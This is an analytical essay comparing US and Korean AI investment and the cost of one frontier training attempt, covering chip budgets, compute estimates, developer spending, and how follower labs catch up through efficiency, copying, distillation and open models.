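The shares use 2025 GDP of roughly $31 trillion for the United States and 2,650 trillion won for Korea. Using 2025 GDP slightly overstates Korea's shares for 2026 and 2027, because its economy has grown since then.

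The headline ratio depends on the exchange rate. It is 38 at the December 2026 rate, but it was 42 at the rate of a year earlier, when the Assembly passed the 2026 budget. It would have been 44 in July 2026, at the rate of about 1,507 won to the dollar used in Khaleej Times' *South Korea flags record 2027 budget of over $530 billion* (2026). The ratio should therefore be stated no more precisely than "about forty." Korea buys its AI chips in dollars, so the won's rise between July and December let the same budget buy about 13% more chips. It did not change the cost of Korean engineers, who are paid in won.

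A single deal can change the ratio by about as much. If OpenAI had closed its $40 billion round in January 2026 instead of March 2025, the headline ratio would be 33.

The headline ratio also compares US investment in 2025 with Korea's budget for 2026. Using Korea's 2025 budget instead gives a ratio of 115, about three times as high. There is a case for the one-year lag, since companies spend much of what they raise in the following year, but the same lag should then apply to every year compared. US private investment rose by 160% in 2025, so it was about $110 billion in 2024, or 44 times Korea's 2025 budget. Korea's budget then tripled while US investment grew 2.6 times, so the ratio fell a little.

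The ratio of US private investment to Korea's AI budget may not keep falling. To keep it at 38 with Korea's 2027 budget, US private investment would have to rise 67% in 2026, to about $476 billion, which is far slower growth than in 2025.

The US economy is about 16 times the size of Korea's, so dividing by GDP reduces the ratio of US private AI investment to Korea's AI budget from 38 to about 2.5. The Korean state's AI budget for 2026 was 0.37% of GDP, which is a lot of public money for one technology. Spending as a share of GDP is a fair measure of how hard a country is trying, but it has almost no bearing on whether the country can afford a frontier model, because a training run costs the same in a small country as in a large one.

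Korea lags far behind the United States in private AI investment, even for its size. Korean AI companies raised $1.78 billion in 2025, the twelfth-largest total in the world and about as much as companies in Pennsylvania or Virginia. As a share of GDP, that is a tenth of the American level. The United States had 1,953 newly funded AI companies and Korea had 59, which is about twice as many for the size of the American economy. Most of the remaining difference is in how much money each company raises. Very few Korean start-ups can raise the hundreds of millions of dollars that training a large model may take.

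US private investment in generative AI, the part of the American total closest to foundation models, was $163.6 billion. Stanford HAI publishes no matching figure for Korea, so the table uses Korea's whole 2026 AI budget, which makes the gap look smaller. For 2027, the science ministry has set aside 5.6 trillion won ($4.2 billion) specifically for top-tier models and related technology, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Using that figure brings the ratio back up to 39.

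### What both totals leave out

Quid's definition excludes research that a company pays for from its own revenue, so the $285.9 billion includes essentially none of what Google spends on its Gemini models or what Meta spends on its own models. It also excludes Samsung's and Naver's AI research in Korea, and most of the foundation model project. Of the three teams still in that project, only Upstage depends on the kind of funding rounds that Quid counts. SK Telecom is a listed company, and LG AI Research belongs to the LG group.

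Capital expenditure is an even larger omission. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other lasting assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That is over 40% more than total private investment in US AI companies. The two totals should not be added, because they can count the same dollar twice. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing capacity, so part of the money they raise from investors goes to cloud companies, which use their income to build data centres. Some of the data centres are also outside the US. In 2025 Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Google announced $6.4 billion for Germany.

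Korea also has spending of this kind. The government wants the country to have 260,000 AI chips, with the state buying 50,000 and the four largest private groups buying 210,000, according to ZDNet Korea's *[현장] 과기정통부 "한국, 반도체·ICT·제조 강점"…AI 풀스택으로 G3 도약* (2026). If the groups buy their share, about four-fifths of the planned chips will be counted in neither the AI budget nor Korea's $1.78 billion of private investment. It is unclear how much these purchases would help a Korean frontier model, because the groups may want the chips mainly for their factories and cloud services.

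The US figure covers only private investment, so comparing it with Korea's public budget leaves out American government support for AI companies, such as federal research grants, defence contracts and state tax breaks for data centres. That support is probably small next to $285.9 billion.

The Korean government also supports AI companies in ways that its AI budget barely shows. The 2026 budget put 1 trillion won into a public growth fund for new industries, according to KBS World's *Quốc hội Hàn Quốc thông qua dự thảo ngân sách năm 2026* (2025). The official AI total includes 0.2 trillion won of that. The fund also raises money from bonds and private investors, so its eventual investment in AI companies could be several times larger. When it invests alongside venture capital firms, Quid's total for Korea might also include the same funding round.

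### China's state funds and the claim of 23 to 1

The omissions most distort the comparison between the United States and China, which appears even more often than the Korean one. Stanford HAI reports that private investment in the United States was 23 times China's $12.4 billion. It adds that the Chinese figure probably understates what China spends because it leaves out government guidance funds, which the Chinese state sets up to earn a return and advance its own priorities. These funds invested an estimated $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including about $184 billion in AI firms.

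The $184 billion from China's guidance funds is more than the $131.8 billion that Chinese AI companies raised from private investors between 2013 and 2025. Stanford HAI gives no guidance-fund figure for 2025, so any corrected ratio is a guess. If the funds spread their investment evenly over the 24 years, they would add about $7.7 billion a year to China's private investment and cut the American lead from 23 to one to about 14 to one. If they invested all of it in the last ten years of the period, they would add about $18 billion a year, and the lead would be about nine to one. In March 2025, China also announced a $138 billion state venture capital fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

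The state money may be worth less than its total suggests, because funds that serve government priorities may back weaker companies than private investors would. Some of it may also overlap with the private deals that Quid records. But the 23 to 1 figure also leaves out Alibaba and Tencent, which can pay for AI research out of their other businesses, so it is not the ratio of what the two countries spend on AI.

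### Depth of capital

Despite these faults, the figures are good evidence of how much capital an American company can raise. In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in its seed round, usually a start-up's first and smallest funding round. That was more than all Korean AI companies combined raised from private investors that year. A country with that much capital can fund several attempts at a frontier model at once and afford for most of them to fail. Korea's government has to choose a few teams, and a wrong choice could delay it by a year or more.

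The gap in capital is also growing. Between 2013 and 2025, American AI companies raised $757.3 billion, about 70 times the $10.8 billion that Korean companies raised. In 2025 alone, they raised 161 times as much. That year accounted for about 38% of the American total since 2013, but 17% of the Korean total. Korea's government has increased its spending quickly enough to keep up so far, partly with tax revenue from a boom in chip sales, which may not last.

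The totals are much weaker evidence of what it costs to build one good model. In 2025 private investors put $1.48 billion into Chinese generative AI companies, less than a hundredth of the American $163.6 billion and less than Korea's private total for AI of all kinds. Yet by late 2026 Chinese developers trailed the American leaders by months, while the best Korean models trailed the Chinese ones. Part of the explanation is that the Chinese figure excludes state and company money, so the Chinese models cost more than $1.48 billion suggests. Even so, the gap in private investment was a very poor predictor of the gap between models. The Korean state's $3.5 billion for its frontier project is more than twice that Chinese total, and whether it is enough depends on the price of the chips, people and data that one attempt needs.

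## Working out what one frontier attempt costs

A frontier attempt has six costs: chips and power, experiments, the final training run, data, staff, and serving the finished model to users. The first three overlap, because a developer uses the same chips for its experiments and its final run. People who quote a price for a model often count only the final run.

Most developers train on GPUs (graphics processing units), such as Nvidia's, or on similar chips from Google and Amazon. A developer that buys the chips also needs servers, cooling, storage, a building and a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one model at once. A developer that rents them pays a cloud company for all of this.

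Electricity is a small part of the cost. If each of 10,000 new GPUs draws 3 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster needs 30 megawatts. At about 180 won per kilowatt-hour, roughly what large Korean factories pay, a year of power costs 47 billion won ($36 million), or about 1% of what Korea plans to pay for the chips. Finding enough power in the right place can still delay a data centre. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in July that Korean AI data centres would need about 8.4 gigawatts by 2029, according to the news agency Newspim. A 30-megawatt cluster would use less than 0.5% of that.

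Developers can collect much of their training text free from the web, but they pay for licensed archives, cleaning, and exercises that experts write or check. Staff are expensive because few people have trained very large models and rich companies compete for them. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered researchers enormous pay packages to join Meta and hand-delivered soup to some of them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

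### Why a price for the final run misleads

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known example of a strong model trained at low cost. Its technical report, published in December 2024, put the final training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. A month later, after DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, partly because many investors mistook the $5.6 million for the full cost of catching up.

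DeepSeek reported the figure honestly, stating that it left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also left out salaries and data, and it priced the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for exactly the hours it needed. Buying 2,048 such chips at perhaps $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million.

Experiments are the largest omission. A mistake in the final run could waste months of the whole cluster's time, so a developer first trains many small models, changing one thing at a time, such as the data mixture or the arrangement of the model's layers. It repeats the promising variants at larger sizes to check that the advantage survives, and fits a curve to the results to predict the full-sized model's performance. Some experiments fail, and some produce complete models that the company never releases. The later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded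 for success, also need experiments.

Small experiments can together cost more than the final training run. If the final run costs $100 million and a typical experiment costs 1% of that, 300 experiments cost $300 million, and the final run is a quarter of the total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released accounted for a minority of that spending.

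MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, reported in June 2025 that the reinforcement learning stage (practice with rewards) of training its M1 model had cost $534,700 in chip rent. According to its listing documents, it spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of that year, more than 260 times as much. Z.ai spent about $1 million a day on research compute in the first half of 2025, so DeepSeek's $5.6 million would have covered less than six days of its spending.

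Some of this research also serves later models, so charging all of it to one model would be unfair. A newcomer, though, has no earlier research of its own. It can skip some of the work by using what others have published or released, but it still has to cover the cost of its own mistakes.

### What developers spend

MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. Epoch AI sorted those accounts into categories and did the same for Anthropic, using press reports of its finances. Anthropic then published its own accounts on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before a company sells shares. The last row of the table uses estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, because Anthropic doesn't disclose exactly how it divides its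 compute.

| Developer and period | Research and training compute | Compute for serving users | Staff and everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m (59%) | $9m (3%) | $120m (38%) | $312m |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m (45%) | $38m (12%) | $134m (43%) | $314m |
| Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | $4.1bn (42%) | $2.7bn (28%) | $2.9bn (30%) | $9.7bn |
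| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at least $5.9bn (35%) | at most $3.0bn (18%) | about $8.0bn (47%) | about $17.0bn |

In 2025 Anthropic spent more on research compute than on serving users, although it already had $4.5 billion of revenue. The two Chinese companies, which had far fewer paying customers, spent very little on serving them. A Korean developer's spending would probably look like Z.ai's at first, with more than half going to research compute and almost none to serving users.

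The $6.8 billion usually quoted for Anthropic's 2025 compute is the sum of the first two columns and comes from projections made that December. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's investor prospectus put the figure at $7.33 billion, about three times the 2024 level, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. The higher figure may partly reflect a broader definition, since it covers "infrastructure" as well as compute.

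Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. Spending also rose during the half-year. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, and Tom's Hardware puts revenue at $2.08 for every dollar of compute, which implies about $5.6 billion of compute in those three months. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion over the half-year and brought in $16.3 billion, so Anthropic's customers now pay for most of its research, while a national project has to find the same money elsewhere.

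The Korea Times article gives a much larger figure, $518 billion, for Anthropic's planned spending on computing obligations in the coming year. That would be about eleven times its annual revenue at the second quarter's pace, and is probably a mistake. Tom's Hardware counted $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments at the end of June and about $245 billion signed since. Those add up to about $511 billion, but the contracts run for years, some of them into 2036. The $518 billion is almost certainly a similar multi-year total. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered the capacity.

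OpenAI has not published a filing, so its figures are less certain. Stanford HAI's figure of $16.3 billion for OpenAI's compute in 2025 is consistent with audited accounts that reached the press. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, those accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. The best evidence for 2026 is testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported by Epoch AI, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute. That is a plan, but he gave it under oath, and the company's recent growth makes it believable.

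### The frontier project's budget

Korean officials first put the cost of the frontier AI project at 4.7 trillion won, but the budget that the National Assembly passed in December has 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent. Both figures very probably refer to the same project, and the difference is unlikely to be a cut. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026) itemises the September request as 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs, 800 billion for data and 25 billion for talent. The total is 4.675 trillion, which becomes 4.7 trillion if rounded and 4.6 trillion if cut off after the first decimal place. A lawmaker was also already calling it a 4.6 trillion won project in October, before the vote (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제*).

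The chip budget works out at 385 million won, or about $290,000, per GPU, which is high compared with other recent Korean purchases.

| Purchase | GPUs | Cost | Cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver's data centre in Sejong, first stage | about 100,000, Blackwell and Vera Rubin | about $10bn | $100,000 |
| State purchase, 2026 | 10,000, including Vera Rubin | 2.08tn won | $157,000 |
| Frontier AI project, 2027 | 10,000, Vera Rubin class | 3.85tn won | $290,000 |

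The Naver figures come from Dünya's *Yapay zekâda 3 dev güçlerini birleştiriyor*. Naver's first stage has only 2 kilowatts of power per GPU, so most of its chips are probably Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation. The state purchase also includes more than one chip model. It covers servers, racks, cooling, storage and networking, according to ZDNet Korea's *'베라루빈' 확보 속도전* (2026). In March officials expected it to buy about 15,000 GPUs, but by June the number was 10,000, as 최 (2026) reported in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. Newer chips probably explain most of the fall.

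Even so, the ministry should explain why its price is nearly three times Naver's. At $100,000 each, the same money would buy about 29,000 GPUs. Korea would be better off with the 10,000 Vera Rubin chips unless each of the cheaper GPUs were at least a third as fast.

The 385 million won also has to cover more than the chip. Bae said in July that 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would cost about 3.5 trillion won, and Newspim noted that the network, software platform and cooling would be extra. At that price, only 350 billion won is left for everything else. But the won has risen since then, and at the December rate the same chips would cost about 3.1 trillion won, leaving nearly 800 billion won, or a fifth of the chip budget. The exchange rate on the day of purchase could therefore matter more to the project than the ministry's negotiations.

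The data budget is meant to produce about 1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so the purchased data would be a small, high-quality part of the training data. The price is about $600 per million tokens, or less than a tenth of a cent per English word. Paying writers even five cents a word would cost about sixty times as much, so most of the data will have to be licensed existing material or machine-generated text that people only partly check.

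The 25 billion won for talent is meant to attract 20 researchers from abroad, according to *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (조, 2026). That is about $940,000 per researcher, a good salary but well below what the richest American companies have offered. The state's plan doesn't include other engineers, so the participating companies will presumably pay them. Z.ai's staff cost $72 million in six months of 2025. A Korean team on that scale would cost about 190 billion won a year.

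Serving users is also outside the project's budget. The closest Korean figure is for a separate programme, "AI for Everyone", which has 250 billion won for 2027 to give the public a free chatbot and agents that run on Korean models. A ministry official said the money would be enough to rent about 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, part of the Blackwell generation, and support 10 million users a day. That comes to about $19 per daily user for the year, which may well be enough for chat. But at the prices Artificial Analysis recorded in the summer, $19 would pay for six complex tasks on Claude Fable 5, or about 600 on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

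The size of the private contribution is still uncertain. Companies must match the state's money, but according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐*, opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha described the plan in October as 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. The combined 16 trillion won would be about $12 billion, close to Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses. Bae replied that the government had not yet decided how it would invest. Until companies sign, only the state's 4.7 trillion won is safe to plan around.

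### What 10,000 GPUs can do in 90 days

The total computation in a training run equals the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed the run achieves in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. Three of these four numbers are easy to get wrong.

Vera Rubin's advertised speed, the number in 최's headline, is 35 quadrillion operations per second. Nvidia quotes that speed for calculations with 4-bit numbers, which are very coarse. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, and doubling the number of bits roughly halves the speed, to about 17.5 quadrillion.

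No run achieves the full speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Averaged over the GPU-hours of the main run, that is about 17% of the H800's 8-bit speed, which is a cautious figure. Better software and a faster network might raise it to 30%.

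A 90-day run has 7.776 million seconds. At 30% of the 8-bit speed, the sum is:

10,000 × 1.75 × 10<sup>16</sup> × 0.3 × 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 4.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

| Assumption | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, 17% of full speed | 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8-bit numbers, 30% of full speed | 4.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 4-bit numbers, 30% of full speed | 8.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

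All three results exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, California's legal threshold for a frontier model. The middle one is more than 100 times the computing used to train DeepSeek V3 and a little below the roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. So the cluster could do a training run about as large as the largest of mid-2025.

The current runs of the leading developers are harder to estimate because the companies have published very little about them. According to Epoch AI, data on closed models are limited after early 2025, and the computing used in frontier runs grew four- to fivefold a year until then. If that growth continued, a leading run in mid-2027 would use about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, roughly 25 times as many as the Korean one. Growth may have slowed, since developers now put more effort into the later stages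 of training, so the 25-fold gap is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Total chips are a firmer comparison. Epoch AI converts each developer's chips into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. Measured by 8-bit performance, a Vera Rubin GPU is worth about nine H100s, so Korea's 10,000 would be worth about 88,000. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, when Anthropic probably had more than a million. With a tenth of its chips at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have done a training run about twice as large as Korea could with its entire cluster.

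Korea's planned cluster of 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would still be about 50 times as fast as the largest allocation in its foundation model project, where teams have had between 500 and 735 B200s each. OpenAI built GPT-4o, released in May 2024, with a fleet not much bigger than the planned Korean one, while also using that fleet to serve ChatGPT.

Delivery is a bigger worry than speed. Officials presented the state's 2026 GPU purchase to bidders in March 2026 and expect to finish installing the GPUs during 2027. If the frontier project starts in March 2027 and goes at the same pace, some of its GPUs may not be running until late 2028. The team has to run experiments before the final run, so it would need other chips in the meantime. The government has bought or ordered about 29,000 other GPUs and is due to decide by the end of December how to allocate them in 2027. Lending the project several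 thousand of them would probably bring its first model forward more than any increase in the 2027 budget would.

### One run or a year of research

Korea can afford one large run. If the GPUs last five years, running the whole cluster for 90 days uses up about $143 million of their value and $9 million worth of electricity. The total is around 4% of the state's money, so the project could repeat a failed run several times before cost became the main problem. As DeepSeek did, a ministry could truthfully announce the cost of a final run, which at frontier scale would be about $150 million.

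The state's $3.5 billion cannot pay for a year of research at a leading AI company. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on research, training and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the state's money would have lasted about three and a half months, or seven months with equal private money. The $3.5 billion would cover less than four weeks of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, which includes serving users.

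These comparisons are a little unfair to Korea, because it would own its chips and could use them for years, while Anthropic mostly rents. Spread over five years, the Korean cluster costs about $620 million a year, including electricity. Anthropic's research compute at the pace of early 2026 costs about $12 billion a year, nearly 20 times as much. That is close to the ratio between OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 and Korea's planned cluster. If the full 16 trillion won arrived and the project spent it in the same proportions, it could buy about 34,000 GPUs, equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s. Colossus 1, a single xAI data centre that Anthropic rents alongside its other capacity, is that size.

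The project looks much better funded when compared with the Chinese developers. The Korean state's money would have covered all of Z.ai's costs for more than five years at its early 2025 rate of spending, and the planned cluster's yearly cost is well above what Z.ai was then spending on research compute. Z.ai has almost certainly raised its spending since, and it had years of experience that a new Korean venture would have to assemble from several companies. But it went on to release GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated highly among open models. Judging by Z.ai, the project can afford the ministry's more modest target of competing with the leading Chinese open models.

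## What a late entrant can get more cheaply

Z.ai's results are part of a wider pattern. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Yet Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones.

Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of only seven months since 2023, less than compute alone would suggest. The computing used in frontier training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year until early 2025, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about a year and a half behind (log 10 / log 4.5 ≈ 1.5). This estimate is rough because it assumes that a developer's total compute and its largest training run grow at the same rate.

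A follower can save compute by inventing more efficient methods, copying the leaders' methods, training on the output of stronger models, or starting from a model that someone else has published. Ho covers the first three and asks whether each helps the follower more than the leader. A new method that doubles what every developer gets from a chip, for example, would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

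### Inventing more efficient methods

DeepSeek has the best record of any Chinese developer here, and two of its inventions show where the savings come from.

To draw on earlier text as it writes, a language model stores two lists of numbers for each token: a key, used to calculate how relevant the token is now, and a value, which holds the information to take from it. In a long document, these lists fill much of a chip's fast memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), from 2024, compresses each token's keys and values into one short list, stores only that, and expands it when needed. The Korean model Motif 3 uses a variant. Based on the dimensions in its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), it stores about 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with roughly 4,100 for uncompressed keys and values. The same chip can therefore handle longer documents or serve more users.

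Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes it cheaper to train a model through practice. The model tries the same problem several times, and a program marks each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight attempts are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. The usual older method trains a second network to predict the mark, whereas GRPO uses the group's average and so avoids the cost of that network.

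DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for OpenAI's o1. Ho suggests that a shortage of chips may encourage inventions like GRPO, since a small developer loses much less than a leader when a gamble fails.

He still doubts that followers have the overall advantage in invention. Developers need compute to test whether an idea works at full size, and some ideas, including the Transformer design behind nearly all language models, help more as models grow. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a ratio of about two to one after adjusting for prices. The Transformer, reasoning models and the scaling laws that predict how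 models improve with size all came from Google or OpenAI.

Published methods also spread to everyone. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in 24 of its 93 layers. American developers can read the same papers. Outsiders can't tell how much these developers have borrowed or how efficient their unpublished methods are, so Ho's judgement on this route rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

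### Copying what the leaders have shown

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and said little about how it had trained the model. But other developers learned from the release that a model does much better on hard problems if it works through them at length before answering. They could guess that OpenAI had mainly rewarded the model for solving problems with checkable answers. They could then try this on small models and scale up what worked. DeepSeek published R1 four months later, and other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute than OpenAI.

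Ho's other example is RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics built it within seven months of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the computing.

Copying doesn't eliminate a follower's research costs, either. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can read everything others publish. Leaders also copy, perhaps faster than followers do. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

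His objection about timing matters most for Korea. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day the leader released it, a new training run would take perhaps three months, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Copying therefore cannot produce parity. But a country that has chosen to stay six months behind has already accepted that delay, so copying is much more useful to it than Ho's conclusion implies.

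### Distillation

In the strict sense, distillation uses the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next word, not just the text it writes. Outsiders can seldom do this with a closed model, because its owner sells them little more than finished answers.

Teaching a smaller model to reason through distillation takes little text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. That is less than a three-thousandth of the text it had used to train V3, the model it built R1 on. The smaller models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that had already learned language and general knowledge, so the examples only had to teach them to reason.

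| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The 7-billion-parameter model reaches 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA. Each GPQA question has four answer choices, so random guessing would average 25%, and the smallest model scores less than nine points above that.

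The second column also understates R1's size. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, while the Qwen models use all of theirs. Total size seems to matter for knowledge. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, found a correlation of 0.82 between total parameters and score across nine open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models about twice its size. A small model can learn a way of working from a teacher much more easily than it can learn all of the teacher's knowledge.

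The savings look smaller when Ho considers broad ability. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers didn't rely on distillation alone, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. He also looks at OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual recall.

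Ho calls this evidence patchy, but guesses from it that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. Of his three routes, only distillation clearly favours the follower, because a leader can distil its own large models into cheaper ones but has no stronger model from another developer to learn from.

If the gain is fourfold, a tenfold gap shrinks to 2.5-fold, and the rough calculation above gives a lag of about seven months. This matches the actual Chinese average, but partly by luck, since a threefold gain would give about ten months and a fivefold gain between five and six. For the nearly 20-fold gap between Anthropic's research compute and Korea's planned cluster, a fourfold gain gives a lag of about 13 months.

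Distillation does not replace a model's own practice by trial and error. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who writes about open models, argues that a model needs large amounts of this practice to reason well in many settings. A follower must still build the exercises and pay for the chips to run them.

### Starting from someone else's model

A follower can also skip the first and longest stage of training by downloading a model and training it further. DeepSeek did this with Qwen, which Alibaba had already paid to train. Almost all Korean start-ups the size of Motif Technologies, which built Motif 3, work this way, according to a July article in the Dong-A Ilbo, a Korean newspaper.

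Further training can improve a model a lot. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built from Kimi K3, scored 3.5 points higher than K3 on *JFinBench* with the same 2.8 trillion parameters.

This route helps followers more than leaders, who already have better models of their own. It gives no follower an advantage over the others, though, because anyone can download the same file. A country that relies on it also has to wait for each new release. Teams in Korea's foundation model project can't take this route because they must train all their parameters from scratch, but they are allowed to use other people's designs.

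Some developers now publish enough for a follower to repeat their whole training process. *K2-Horizon* (2026), released in November, comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. In the developers' comparison with four other open-weight models, it came first on two benchmarks and second on eight. A Korean team could train its own model on that recipe and own the result outright, though it would still need the chips.

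### The open releases of summer 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, three months after Ho's essay, and it is the best evidence so far that he underrated the followers. K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ranked third behind those two on the Intelligence Index. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), counts K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and ahead of Fable 5 on 12.

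Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out the same summer. Cloutier and colleagues say both models can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success, and that R1 never could. They also found that followers now start closer to the frontier. On their combined scale, the best open model was 35.8 points behind at the start of the period they call early scaling, and 12.1 points behind when reasoning models arrived.

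The blogger thinks K3's results overstate its ability. The 35 benchmarks included no cybersecurity tests, no tests on very long documents and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Overall, the analysis puts K3 four to five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI also acknowledges "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

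On the Intelligence Index, however, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain this, as could tuning models to public tests. It may also be easier to improve when someone else has shown what to aim for.

Moonshot's announcement gives no training cost for K3, and Cloutier and colleagues give none for GLM-5.3, but a rough estimate is possible for K3's main run. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts (specialised sub-networks) at a time, so perhaps 50 billion of its parameters are active. If Moonshot trained it on 25 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the run took about 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a little over twice DeepSeek V3's total, and would cost about $13 million at the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed.

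That figure would leave out most of the cost. When reports put the training cost of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at $4.6 million, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that the number was not official and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot does seem to have fewer chips than its rivals. It trained K2 Thinking on Nvidia's older H800s, and one of its executives said that American companies had more high-end GPUs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* (2025).

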